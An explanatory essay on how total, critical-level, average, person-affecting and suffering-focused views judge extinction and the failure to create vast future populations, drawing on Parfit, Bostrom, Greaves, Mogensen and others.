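# How person-affecting and suffering-focused ethics judge the failure to create vast future populations

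## Two losses in extinction, and the terms used to weigh them

Human extinction would involve two losses. About eight billion people would die, and everyone who would have lived after them would never exist. Almost everyone agrees that the deaths would be terrible, but moral philosophers disagree about the people who would never exist. Some regard their absence as by far the larger part of the disaster, and others as no loss at all. This dispute belongs to population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever exist and who they are. It matters in practice because much of the case for treating threats to human survival as a top priority rests on the people who might come later. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, mentions that there could be 10^16 (ten million billion) of them, and perhaps vastly more.

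Even if humanity survives, billions of people will die, many of them horribly and before their time, as Mogensen (2023) points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*. A count of deaths therefore does not capture what is special about extinction. The difference seems to be that if humanity survives, others will outlive those who die. The rest of this report is about how much that matters and why.

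### Parfit's three outcomes

The British philosopher Derek Parfit devised the standard test of where a person stands on extinction. At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's existing population, and a nuclear war that kills 100 percent. Nearly everyone can agree that peace is best and the death of everyone is worst. Parfit asked whether the greater difference is between peace and the 99 percent war, or between the 99 percent war and the death of everyone. He expected most people to choose the first, but he thought the second was "very much greater".

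At today's population, the 99 percent war would kill about 7.9 billion people, and killing everyone would add another 80 million. Counting only deaths, the step from peace to that war is 99 times as large as the step from that war to extinction. Parfit was counting the time that would remain to the survivors and their descendants. He wrote that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and that civilization began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were a day, what has happened so far would fill a fraction of a second.

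Parfit expected two groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who judge outcomes by the sum of happiness, would say that extinction destroys nearly all possible happiness. Other people see little value in a sum of happiness and care about the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world, whose highest achievements may lie centuries ahead. So a person can agree with Parfit about the size of the last step without thinking that failing to create a happy life is a loss.

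Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked members of the public to make a version of this comparison. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered the death toll from 99 to 80 percent so that recovery would seem more plausible. Of the 213 British participants who ranked the outcomes in the expected order, 23 percent judged the step from 80 percent dead to extinction to be the greater one. Of 144 Americans, 19 percent did. Parfit was therefore right about most people, at least in their unprompted answers.

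Those answers are easy to change. A short reminder that humanity could have a long future raised the British share to 50 percent, and a description of that future as free of war and crime, with people much happier than they are now, raised it to 77 percent. Schubert and colleagues conclude that people neglect long-term consequences unless someone points them out, which seems a fair reading of the reminder's effect. The result for the happy future is harder to interpret because participants in that group also read that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. Someone who cared only about the arts and sciences therefore had just as much reason to change their answer.

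Survey answers about the badness of extinction reflect the same mixture of reasons. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, report two American samples and one Chinese sample in which 66 to 70 percent called extinction within a century bad and 21 to 27 percent called it neither good nor bad. The reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, the failure of a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die. Most participants also pictured a catastrophe that killed every living person amid great suffering. Because they were judging the deaths and the missing generations together, their answers don't show how bad they would find the missing generations alone.

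### Sudden death, an end to births, and survival without expansion

Judging the absence of future generations by itself requires setting aside the deaths that extinction would involve. This means distinguishing three kinds of event that discussions of "losing the future" often conflate.

One form of extinction is the sudden death of everyone, for example from an asteroid or an engineered virus. This causes both losses at once, and even a person who cares nothing for future generations has reason to object, because eight billion people would die.

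Humanity could also go extinct without anyone being killed, if everyone became sterile and lived out their lives. Schubert and colleagues tested this version by telling some participants that the catastrophe left 80 or 100 percent of the world's population unable to have children. The share of British participants who found the step to extinction greater rose from 23 to 47 percent. In the American sample it rose from 19 to 29 percent, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Mass sterility would still do a lot of harm to people who already exist. Those who wanted children could not have them, and the last generation would grow old with nobody younger to look after it or carry on what it started. Humanity would also come to an end, which some people would regret apart from any effect on anyone's welfare.

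Suppose that nobody dies early and nobody loses the ability to have children. Humanity lives on Earth, in good conditions, for as long as the planet stays habitable, and never settles anywhere else. A great many people would still live, but the far greater numbers who could have lived on other planets and around other stars never would. Survival without expansion is the only one of these events that is purely a failure to create a vast population, because it harms no living person and the species goes on.

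Realistic cases are rarely this simple. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes climate change so extreme that it permanently and massively reduces the number of people the Earth can support at one time, without making extinction come sooner. She also describes a nuclear war or pandemic that leaves a small population living at subsistence level, with advanced civilization never returning. In both cases, far fewer people come to exist than might have, but many people also suffer ordinary harms, such as dying in the war or going hungry on a hotter planet. Someone can object to those harms without having any opinion about the people who never come to exist.

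### The word "desirable"

Whether survival without expansion counts as an existential catastrophe depends on how one interprets the definition of existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013): a risk that threatens either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or "the permanent and drastic destruction of ...". His earlier definition, in *Existential Risks* (2002), covered outcomes that would annihilate such life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential, and did not include the word "desirable".

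The half of the definition about extinction is fairly descriptive. The word "premature" is needed because, as Greaves observes, the laws of thermodynamics guarantee that humanity will die out eventually, and extinction after the longest possible run would not be a catastrophe in any sense that bears on decisions. "Earth-originating intelligent life" includes descendants who no longer belong to our species. If people evolve into something else that thinks and feels as much as we do, that need not be terrible.

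Applying the half about potential, by contrast, requires a theory of value to determine which developments are desirable. If humanity could fill the galaxy with good lives but stayed on Earth, someone who thinks each added good life makes the world better would see a vast loss of potential. A person who thinks added lives make the world neither better nor worse would see no loss. And those who expect a settled galaxy to contain more suffering than Earth alone may believe that staying on Earth was the desirable development.

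Greaves encounters the same difficulty in a different way. She wants a definition of existential catastrophe that includes events other than extinction, so she proposes counting any event that is about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. She grants that this benchmark picks out very bad events only if premature extinction would itself be enormously bad, and notes that this is less clear on person-affecting views and on views that give strong priority to reducing suffering. People who hold such views may still want a word for the worst things that could happen to humanity, and she expects them to include a permanent worldwide tyranny.

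"Potential" is also ambiguous. It can mean the best futures still open to humanity, or the expected value of the futures still open, which is the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. Suppose humanity has a 50 percent chance of a future worth 100 and otherwise gets one worth nothing. If some event cuts that chance to 1 percent, the best future is as good as before and still possible, so humanity has lost no potential in the first sense. But the expected value has dropped from 50 to 1. A claim that humanity has lost its potential is incomplete until its author states which of the two has shrunk.

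### Welfare, populations and suffering

The remaining terms are easiest to understand through an example with two people. Ada will exist whatever anyone does, while Ben will exist only if somebody chooses to create him.

Lifetime welfare is a number for how good a whole life is for the person who lives it. In the philosopher Elliott Thornley's scheme, good lives have positive numbers, bad lives have negative numbers, and lives that are neither have zero. If Ada's welfare is 10 and Ben's is 6, both have good lives, but Ada's is better. If Ben's welfare were −3 instead, his life would be bad.

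A population axiology is a theory of how to rank outcomes from better to worse when they may contain different people or different numbers of people. In *Population axiology*, Greaves explains that these outcomes are entire histories, so the population includes everyone who ever lives, not just those alive at one moment. In this sense, a village of a hundred that lasts ten thousand years can have a larger population than a town of a thousand that lasts a century. A population axiology must determine whether a history with both Ada and Ben is better than one with Ada alone. It does not by itself settle what anyone must do, since other considerations, such as the rights of Ben's would-be parents, may also matter.

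The total view is the simplest population axiology. The value of an outcome X is the sum of the lifetime welfare of everyone in it:

V(X) = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ = n × w̄

Here w₁ to wₙ are the welfare levels of the n people who ever live, and w̄ is their average. If only Ada ever lives, with welfare 10, the value is 10. Adding Ben at 6 raises it to 16, as would raising Ada's welfare to 16. Adding Ben at −3 instead lowers it to 7.

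This sum depends heavily on where we set zero. Greaves notes that philosophers generally put it at the threshold where a life becomes worth living. If we set the threshold 8 points higher, Ada's life would count as 2 and Ben's 6 would become −2. Adding Ben would then make the outcome worse, although nothing in either life had changed. Moving zero doesn't affect comparisons between outcomes with the same number of people, because it shifts both totals by the same amount.

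Jan Narveson, a Canadian philosopher, expressed a rival idea in 1973 in a slogan that Greaves quotes: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". A person-affecting view, in the sense used from here on, is a view on which, other things equal, we are permitted but not required to create people who would have good lives. If we can raise Ada from 10 to 12, her gain counts in favour of doing it. Ben's 6 leaves us free to create him or not. (The words "other things equal" set aside choices that determine which of two people will exist, the source of what philosophers call the non-identity problem.)

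That definition concerns what we may do, whereas the principle of neutrality concerns value. Under this principle, adding Ben at 6 without affecting Ada makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Someone could reject neutrality, thinking that Ben's existence would improve the world, and still deny that anybody has a duty to create him. Ordinary opinion about value seems lukewarm. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, slightly above the midpoint, though people who disagree with one another could also produce that average.

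The procreative asymmetry adds a prohibition on creating bad lives to the permission not to create good ones. Thomas states it for cases in which creating extra people affects no one else. On his statement, we ought not to create people whose lives would certainly be bad, and we may, but need not, create people whose lives would certainly be good. For example, we must not create Ben if his welfare would be −3, but we may choose whether to create him if it would be 6.

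Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give preventing suffering special priority over creating happiness. Simon Knutsson, who defends one of the strictest of these views, holds that adding beings never makes things better in itself and that positive welfare can never counterbalance illbeing.

The asymmetry classifies whole lives as good or bad, whereas many suffering-focused views also consider the suffering within a good life. Suppose Ben's 6 is the result of 9 units of happiness minus 3 units of suffering. On the total view, his existence is a gain of 6. On negative utilitarianism, which is one of the suffering-focused views, an outcome is worse the more suffering it contains, and happiness cannot make up for it. Ben's existence adds 3 units of suffering, so creating him makes the outcome worse unless he would spare Ada more than 3 units of hers. Milder suffering-focused views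 let happiness compensate for suffering but give suffering more weight. If a unit of suffering weighs twice as much as a unit of happiness, Ben's life still counts as plus 3; if it weighs five times as much, his life counts as minus 6.

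## Why lost potential is a catastrophe on the total view

On the total view, the loss from extinction grows with the number of good lives that would otherwise have followed. Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) gives the best-known estimate of how many there could have been. It starts from the fact that stars are already burning with nobody there to use their energy. Each year before humanity settles other star systems, some of that energy is lost for good, and Bostrom tried to estimate how many people it could have supported.

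### From stars to lives

The calculation covers the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, which Bostrom takes to contain about 10^13 stars. He borrows an estimate that a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and another that a human brain performs about 10^17 or fewer. If human minds can run on computers, the number that the supercluster could support at once is:

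10^13 stars × 10^42 operations per second per star ÷ 10^17 operations per second per mind = 10^38 minds

If each mind lives about a century, every century of delay means 10^38 fewer lives. A century has roughly 3 × 10^9 seconds, so each second of delay means about 3 × 10^28 fewer lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10^29.

Bostrom's second estimate includes only biological humans, so it doesn't depend on whether a computer could host a conscious person. If 10^10 people could live around an average star, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people at a time. Each second of delay would then prevent more than ten trillion lives. Bostrom attaches little importance to the exact figures and asks the reader to accept only that they are huge.

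These numbers look like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible, but Bostrom concluded that safety matters far more than speed. His reasoning can be put into a short formula that he does not himself give. Let T be the number of years for which the settled galaxies would support life and p the probability that humanity gets to settle them. If value builds up at a steady rate, the expected value of the future is proportional to p × T. A delay of d years reduces this to p × (T − d). Raising p by one percentage point exactly makes up for the delay when

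(p + 0.01) × (T − d) = p × T, which gives d = 0.01 × T ÷ (p + 0.01).

Galaxies last for billions of years. With T at one billion and p at 0.99, d comes to 10 million years, and a longer T or a lower p makes it longer still. Hence Bostrom's claim that one percentage point of existential risk is worth a delay of over 10 million years. Any delay that people could cause today would last years or decades. (He reached a more mixed verdict for utilitarians who count only people who exist anyway.)

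The potential loss is vast even if humanity never leaves Earth. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) supposes that Earth supports a billion people at a time for another billion years, which makes 10^16 lives of about a century each. Cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. He gives a lower bound of 10^34 years of life for biological humans throughout the accessible universe, or about 10^32 century-long lives.

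Going by the last two figures, a humanity that stayed on Earth for a billion years would have one life for every 10^16 it could have had. If all those lives were equally good, then on the total view, staying on Earth would lose almost as much value as dying out.

Some critics accept that added lives have value but doubt how much is gained by protecting them. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023), argues that saving a dangerous future is worth less. Suppose that every century carries a 20 percent risk of extinction and that each century humanity survives is equally valuable. The expected value of the future is then four centuries' worth. Halving this century's risk raises that to four and a half, a gain of half a century's value. If the risk were 2 percent in every century, halving it for this century would add the same amount. The gain is astronomical only if the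 risk falls very low at some point and stays there.

The economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden question whether preventing extinction is uniquely valuable in *Is Extinction Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (2025). They consider a war that kills half of all people and destroys half of all capital. In standard economic models, people decide how many children to have based on their wages and wealth, which depend on capital per worker. The war leaves that ratio unchanged, so each survivor has as many children as they would have had without the war, and the population is permanently half what it would have been. On the total view, such a war would eliminate half the future's value, even though humanity survives. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes Bostrom's rule of thumb that altruists should maximize the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, arguing that many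 other interventions rival this in expected value.

### The premises behind the loss

Bostrom needs four premises to conclude that failing to create 10^38 possible lives would be a loss: that adding a good life adds value, that this value doesn't shrink as the number of lives grows, that later lives count as much as earlier ones, and that the lives would be good on balance.

The calculation fails without the first premise. If adding a good life makes an outcome neither better nor worse, adding 10^38 of them adds no value. In 2013, Bostrom stipulated that a life's value does not depend on whether the person already exists or has yet to be created. He presented this as a simplification and did not try to defend it.

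Dropping the second premise has a less obvious effect. On what philosophers call variable value theories, extra people matter a lot when few people ever live and very little when many do. Mogensen gives the general form:

V(X) = g(n) × w̄

Here w̄ is average lifetime welfare and g is a function of the number of people, n, that rises ever more slowly toward a ceiling. One example is g(n) = 10^11 × n ÷ (n + 10^11), whose ceiling is 10^11. Roughly 10^11 people have lived so far, which puts g at half its ceiling. Another 10^16 people on Earth, equally well off, would bring g to 99.999 percent of its ceiling. Filling the supercluster could add only the last 0.001 percent. With this choice of g, extinction today would be a very serious loss, but a permanent failure to leave Earth would hardly matter. A much higher ceiling would make expansion important again.

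The third premise rules out discounting, which gives benefits less weight the later they come. At a rate of 1 percent a year, a life 10,000 years from now counts for about 6 × 10^−44 of a life today. Even 10^38 lives then would together count for less than a hundred-thousandth of one present life. Bostrom thinks his conclusion survives some discounting, which is true if the rate is minute or falls towards zero with time. But settling galaxies would take millions of years, so the conclusion fails at the rates people ordinarily apply to money.

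The fourth premise, that the future lives would be worth living, determines whether failing to create them is a loss. On the total view, 10^38 bad lives would be as bad as 10^38 equally good ones would be good. Bostrom thinks the premise assumes little. People commonly suppose that most lives today are worth living, and a civilization able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally favourable conditions. But the ability to provide them doesn't guarantee that anyone will. Mogensen similarly points out that a pessimist can agree with writers who describe how good the future could be and still predict that humanity will waste that potential.

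Animals complicate this premise further, because the total view adds up the welfare of every creature that has any. If one human life with a welfare of 10 comes with twenty farmed animals at −1 each, the total is −10. American farms produced nearly 9 billion broiler chickens in 2007, and Mogensen reports that writers who have examined the birds' conditions disagree about whether their lives are worth living. He also notes that humans displace wild animals. If wild animals have lives slightly above zero, a planet without people could in principle contain more total welfare than one with a flourishing civilization. So the total view favours human survival only given certain beliefs about animals.

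Mogensen describes a variant of the total view that makes human lives harder to outweigh. It records welfare as two numbers, the first for higher goods such as autonomy and understanding and the second for simpler pleasures and pains. Each number is summed separately, and the second total matters only when the first totals are tied. A human life at (1, 0) together with a billion chickens each at (0, −3) gives (1, −3 billion), which ranks above an empty world at (0, 0). Many people will find that result hard to accept, but it shows that on a total view, enough mildly bad lives need not cancel the good ones.

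### Critical levels and averages

Two other population axiologies keep the idea that adding people can make an outcome better, but they set a stricter condition than that the added lives be good. On critical-level utilitarianism, a new life improves the outcome only if its welfare exceeds some level c:

V(X) = (w₁ − c) + (w₂ − c) + … + (wₙ − c) = n × (w̄ − c)

When c is zero, this is the total view. Philosophers who set c above zero claim that the existence of a life between zero and c makes the outcome worse, not that the life is bad for the person living it.

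On average utilitarianism, the value of an outcome is the average welfare of everyone who ever lives:

V(X) = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) ÷ n = w̄

Suppose that Ada has welfare 10 and that somebody could create Ben without affecting her. With a critical level of 4, the three views give these values:

| | Ada alone | Add Ben at 12 | Add Ben at 6 | Add Ben at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view | 10 | 22 (better) | 16 (better) | 13 (better) |
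| Critical level of 4 | 6 | 14 (better) | 8 (better) | 5 (worse) |
| Average view | 10 | 11 (better) | 8 (worse) | 6.5 (worse) |

Ben's life is good for him in every column. If the critical level is 4, creating him makes the outcome worse when his welfare is 3 and better when it is 6. On the average view, creating him is an improvement only if he is better off than Ada.

Philosophers often adopt a positive critical level to escape what Parfit called the repugnant conclusion. On the total view, 1,001 people at welfare 1 are better than ten people at 100, since the sums are 1,001 and 1,000. However good the ten lives are, a large enough population at welfare 1 would be better. With a critical level of 4, the scores for the original two populations become −3,003 and 960, so the smaller population is better.

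With a critical level of 4, a vast future of 10^38 people is an enormous gain if they have welfare 6 and an enormous loss if they have welfare 3. The answer can also depend on how a civilization divides the same amount of experience into lives. The total view assigns a value of 10 to one life at 10, two lives at 5, or ten lives at 1, while the critical-level view assigns them 6, 2 and −30. This matters for Bostrom's larger estimate, because software minds need not live for a century. The economist Robin Hanson has predicted an economy in which copies of scanned human brains do most of the work, many of them running for only minutes or hours. Mogensen observes that such a future would probably be a moral catastrophe on a critical-level view, even if every copy enjoyed its brief life.

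The average view limits what a large population can add. Suppose N people have lived with average welfare b, and m more could live at welfare w. Adding them changes the average by

m × (w − b) ÷ (N + m).

However large m becomes, this change never exceeds the difference between w and b. If past lives averaged 10 and all future lives would be at 12, a future of any length would improve the outcome by less than 2. If future lives would be at 10, extinction would make the outcome worse on this measure only by harming those who die.

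When N is much larger than m, however, the average changes almost in proportion to m × (w − b), so the view ranks additions much as a critical-level view with c equal to b would. Mogensen draws a strange consequence from this. Wild animals make up most of the creatures that have ever had welfare on Earth, and some writers think their lives are bad on average. If so, b is negative, and adding people whose lives are slightly bad would count as an improvement. An average utilitarian might therefore welcome humanity's survival for a reason that doesn't depend on people being happy. But she would also need to know how well lives are going on other inhabited planets, if there are any.

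### How much depends on the total view

Bostrom thinks the astronomical waste argument extends beyond total utilitarianism to any view on which a significant part of value adds up across people and does not depend on when they live. That part can include relationships, noble character or the appreciation of beauty as well as pleasure. Mogensen describes prioritarianism, which differs from the total view by giving more weight to benefits to the worse off. Good lives still add value without limit on this view, so lost potential can also be an astronomical loss.

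Mixed views often reach the same result. Someone might give 99 percent of the weight to the diversity of ways of life, which soon reaches a ceiling, and 1 percent to the sum of welfare. One percent of 10^38 is still 10^36, so the sum dominates. Capping how much any single consideration can contribute would prevent this. A cap seems reasonable, since without one a concern given 1 percent of the weight can decide everything, but it means giving up the idea that a billion more good lives always matter as much as the last billion.

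If future lives would be good on balance, the total view implies that failing to create a vast future population is an astronomical loss. Other views can imply this too, but only if added lives contribute something that keeps growing with their number. A person may regret extinction for reasons unrelated to the number of future people, but those reasons alone don't support calculations in which reducing extinction risk by a millionth of a percentage point outweighs saving millions of lives.

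### Rival definitions of lost potential

Writers have tried to define existential catastrophe without assuming so much about value. The simplest definition, which needs no theory of value, counts only events that end the existence of our descendants. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) considers this definition first and rejects it as too narrow. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the Earth, uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion and rules for thousands of years, until a supervolcano kills everyone. The definition counts only the eruption as the existential catastrophe, though most of the damage was done when the regime took power.

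Bostrom's definition covers this case because it includes destroying the potential for desirable development. His 2013 paper also sorts existential catastrophes into four classes by how they relate to "technological maturity", which means having close to the greatest feasible economic productivity and control over nature. In the first class, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In the second, which Bostrom calls permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity. In the third, it reaches maturity in a way that realizes only a small part of the possible value and cannot be corrected. In the fourth, it reaches maturity in good shape but is later ruined.

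Bostrom notes that he defines extinction and permanent stagnation in purely descriptive terms, while the two classes of catastrophe that follow technological maturity require value judgments. This affects how he classifies a humanity that lives well on Earth for a billion years and never expands. If its technology levels off far below the maximum, the case counts as permanent stagnation however good the lives are. If humanity develops the means to settle the galaxy but chooses to stay on Earth, it has reached maturity, because Bostrom requires only that the capabilities be available. Staying is then a catastrophe only if it wastes most of the value humanity could have produced, and a person who sees no loss in populations that never exist can deny that it does. She cannot dispute the classification on those grounds when the technology levels off, so the descriptive definition is less neutral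 than the one that requires a value judgment.

She could still say that a catastrophe in Bostrom's sense need not be bad, and he states himself that existential catastrophes are not bad by definition. But he also calls stagnation comparable in seriousness to extinction, mainly because mature technology could produce astronomical numbers of long and fulfilling lives. That reason depends on added lives having value.

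In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe more briefly, as the destruction of humanity's longterm potential. He deliberately leaves open how the set of possible futures determines that potential. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis, *Are existential risks just about humanity*, quotes his explanation that "humanity" is not meant to exclude the value of other animals, the environment or whatever succeeds our species. Ord's definition is compatible with almost any theory of value, so it doesn't settle by itself whether a permanent stay on Earth would destroy humanity's potential.

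Cotton-Barratt and Ord define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value, which makes the role of probability explicit. By "value" they mean whatever we care about and want in the world. They were dissatisfied with Bostrom's word "permanent" because a totalitarian regime might take over but leave humanity a slight chance of escape. If humanity did escape, the loss wouldn't have been permanent, but the takeover would still clearly have been the sort of event to avoid. Under their definition, the takeover is a catastrophe as soon as it happens, and losing the remaining chance of escape would be a second one. An escape would be an "existential eucatastrophe", their name for an event that greatly increases expected value.

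Greaves argues that definitions in terms of potential amount to definitions in terms of expected value, if potential is properly understood as the future's expected value given how people are likely to behave. If potential meant the best future that remains possible, hardly anything could destroy it, since even after extinction a quantum fluctuation could in principle restore humanity. If it meant the expected value provided humanity acts as well as possible, a locked-in dictatorship might not count as destroying it, because part of the danger of dictatorship is that humanity will not act well.

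Greaves also makes the "large fraction" precise by comparing the loss with what would be lost if everyone went extinct immediately and painlessly. In simplified notation, an event C is an existential catastrophe if

E(V) − E(V given C) > α × [E(V) − E(V given X)],

where E(V) is expected value before the event, X is painless extinction, and α is a large fraction such as 0.9. Suppose the future is worth 100 in expectation, extinction would bring that to 0, and a dictatorship would bring it to 5. The dictatorship costs 95, which is more than 90, so it qualifies. "Given C" has to refer to what the event would cause. Otherwise, people who discovered that an existing dictatorship could never be overthrown would suffer a new catastrophe merely by learning of the old one.

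The formula contains no population axiology, but it works as intended only with some axiologies. On views on which painless extinction is not bad, the right-hand bracket is zero or negative, so any loss, even a slightly worse harvest, passes the test.

Greaves's discussion also bears on whether failing to settle space would be a catastrophe. On a natural understanding of the word, a catastrophe is an event, and never settling another planet is not an event. One could therefore call the first lasting settlement a eucatastrophe without calling its absence a catastrophe, though an event that made settlement far less likely could still be a catastrophe. This affects only the choice of word, because on the total view the missing lives are worth just as much whether or not a particular event prevented them.

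### The charge of unrepresentative values

In a 2021 preprint, *Democratising Risk*, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the study of existential risk depends on values that few people share. In a later version, Cremer and Kemp (2024) repeat this criticism of what they call the techno-utopian approach, which they say is based on three beliefs. Transhumanism holds that exploring forms of life beyond the human has value. Total utilitarianism holds that we should maximize the sum of well-being. Strong longtermism holds that in some situations we should choose whatever we expect to have the best effects on the far future. They grant that not every publication in the field endorses all three.

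Cremer and Kemp's best evidence comes from how Bostrom classifies existential catastrophes. They compare extinction in a nuclear war with a future in which people live sustainably and equitably for a billion years without major technological progress. Bostrom counts both as existential catastrophes, the first as human extinction and the second as permanent stagnation. Cremer and Kemp suspect that many people would find it strange to treat the two as morally equivalent. Bostrom also writes that permanently preventing humans from transforming their own biology might be an existential catastrophe, which few people outside transhumanist circles would take for granted.

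Bostrom would call it a success if humanity realized a reasonably large part of its potential and then died out when the universe could no longer support life. Cremer and Kemp therefore go too far when they say that his scheme counts anything short of the full exploitation of available matter as failure.

Defenders of the field can reply that "potential" and "value" are placeholders that each reader fills in with her own theory. This is a good defense of the definitions given by Ord and by Cotton-Barratt and Ord. Cremer and Kemp regard the expected-value definition as a more abstract version of the same approach, but it does not require added lives to be valuable. The reply is a weaker defense of the claim that existential risk should come before nearly everything else. Bostrom argues for that claim with numbers such as 10^16 and 10^52 lives, which support it only if one accepts the premises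 about adding lives together. Cremer and Kemp are right that a moral theory can condemn extinction without implying that most value lies in the distant future.

They recommend studying extinction and global catastrophe separately from the ethical question of whether extinction would be bad. Greaves's proposal is similar, but she would keep the concept evaluative and use it to guide the choice of events, such as an AI-enabled dictatorship, that scientists can then analyse in more neutral terms.

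Surveys can test whether the values are unrepresentative. Cremer and Kemp cite one in which 23.6 percent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the view that only outcomes determine what is right, and they infer that the share of total utilitarians must be smaller. The inference is sound, but we can learn little from it about how many philosophers accept the total view as a ranking of outcomes. A person can think that more good lives make the world better and also believe in rights that forbid sacrificing anyone for that purpose.

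For transhumanism, Cremer and Kemp use a 2007 survey of 760 members of the World Transhumanist Association, 90 percent of whom were men, with a median age in the early thirties. The survey describes only people who joined the association, and Cremer and Kemp concede that nobody knows how many members of the wider public would accept transhumanist premises if asked.

The evidence on extinction itself is mixed. The unprompted answers that Schubert and colleagues collected fit the charge, but the large shift in answers after a short reminder about the long-term future fits it much less well. Coleman and colleagues found in their surveys that concern about extinction is common, but the reasons participants gave don't show that they were adding up happy lives.

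Caviola and colleagues (2022) tested population ethics more directly, and their results are awkward for every theory. Mogensen, who took part in the research, reports that participants who compared concrete examples of populations tended to judge it good to add people with bad lives to a population that was even worse off, because this raised the average. They did so even when the added people's lives were close to the worst suffering imaginable. On the total view, adding these people makes things worse. When the researchers put the question in the abstract, participants leaned towards judging such additions bad, with a mean rating of 3.31 on a scale from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good), where 4 meant neither good nor bad.

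People followed something like the average view when they looked at examples and moved slightly towards the total view when they considered the principle. Cremer and Kemp describe the study as finding context-dependent support for adding future people, which seems right. It is hard to call the total view representative on this evidence, but the evidence doesn't show that the public has settled on a rival view either. The surveys also didn't compare extinction with a billion good years on Earth without much new technology, which would be the best test of the charge. And as Cremer and Kemp themselves say, the number of people who hold a moral view does not settle whether it is correct.

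## Counting only the people who exist

On the total view, every good life that never happens is a loss. An example in the Uehiro Centre's *How important is population ethics* (2014) helps explain why others disagree. If Lucia and Leo had met, they would have had a daughter, Linda, who would have lived happily. They never meet, so Linda never exists. If a choice can only be bad by being bad for someone who exists, nothing bad has happened, because Linda doesn't exist to miss anything. The same reasoning applies to the 10^38 people who might have filled the supercluster.

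### Present people and necessary people

This reasoning leaves open whose interests do count. On a present-people view, only people alive now matter. On a necessary-people view, people not yet born also matter if they will exist whichever option we choose.

Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, illustrates the difference with a bomb on a 1,000-year timer. Nobody alive today will be there when it explodes, so on a present-people view, planting it harms no one. On a necessary-people view it is a terrible thing to do, since the victims would have existed without the bomb too. (This assumes that planting it doesn't affect who is born over the next thousand years. In practice our choices often do affect that, which makes it harder to say who is necessary.)

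Present-people and necessary-people views agree about extinction tomorrow, because all the victims are alive today and the people who would have been born later are contingent, existing only if humanity survives. They disagree about later extinction. If it would happen in 100 years, hardly any of its victims are alive now, so a present-people view gives almost no reason to prevent it, while a necessary-people view gives as much reason as there would be to save everyone alive at that time. Lewis notes that money spent on reducing extinction risk even a decade from now does less good on a present-people view, because some of today's people will have died and their replacements don't count.

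Present-people views make a person's moral weight depend on when a decision is made, which is hard to defend. A child born in 2030 has no weight in a decision made in 2026 and full weight in one made in 2031, though the child's life is the same in both cases. Someone who holds such a view can therefore predict that she will regret some of today's decisions once the people she ignored are born.

A necessary-people view avoids that problem, but both views face another. Suppose someone could create Ben and knows that his life would be constant agony. Ben isn't alive now, and he won't exist unless somebody creates him, so his suffering doesn't count against creating him on either view. Most people find this unacceptable, and the procreative asymmetry is an attempt to avoid it without accepting a duty to create happy people. Still, one bad implication may not refute a theory in this field. Greaves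 finds that every existing population axiology faces serious objections, and reports proofs that no axiology can satisfy certain sets of intuitively compelling requirements.

On both views, humanity loses nothing if it lives well on Earth and never settles the galaxy, because the people who would have lived around other stars do not exist now and would exist only if we chose to settle there. Extinction is bad on these views because it harms the people it kills.

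### The value of a lower risk

Bostrom (2003) considered how much preventing extinction would matter to a utilitarian who cares about people who exist or will exist but not about people who merely could. Sudden extinction would cut about 40 years from each of six billion lives, a loss of 240 billion years of life. Bostrom thought this was in the same range as the harm done by poverty, hunger and disease. He concluded that such a utilitarian should see existential risk as a "very important but not completely dominating concern", and that whether she should work on it would depend on where she could do the most good.

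With today's population of about eight billion, the loss would be 320 billion years of life. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save the equivalent of 80 million present lives in expectation, or 3.2 billion years of life. Few other projects could do that much good. But a reduction of a millionth of a percentage point would be worth only 80 present lives, compared with 100 million when future people are also counted.

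In 2018, Lewis made an early estimate of what reducing the risk of extinction might cost. He assumed a population of 7.6 billion with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, so extinction would deprive each person of 32.5 years on average, or 247 billion years in all. He put the risk of extinction at 1 percent over the century, or 0.01 percent each year, and assumed that a project costing $1 billion a year would reduce that risk by a hundredth of its size. With those numbers, one year of the project lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million and saves 247,000 years of life in expectation, at about $4,000 each. Lewis then replaced his uncertain inputs with ranges, which produced a mean of $9,200 per year of life and a range of $1,500 to $26,000.

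He estimated that this is worse value than the best global health programmes but better than additional health care spending in rich countries. He called the model a first pass and warned that reasonable changes to the distributions could shift the result by a factor of two. The assumed level of risk matters more. If the risk this century is 10 percent, and the project still reduces it by a hundredth of its size, each year of life costs a tenth as much. So two people who disagree about whether to fund this work may be disagreeing about how likely extinction is, even if only one of them accepts the total view.

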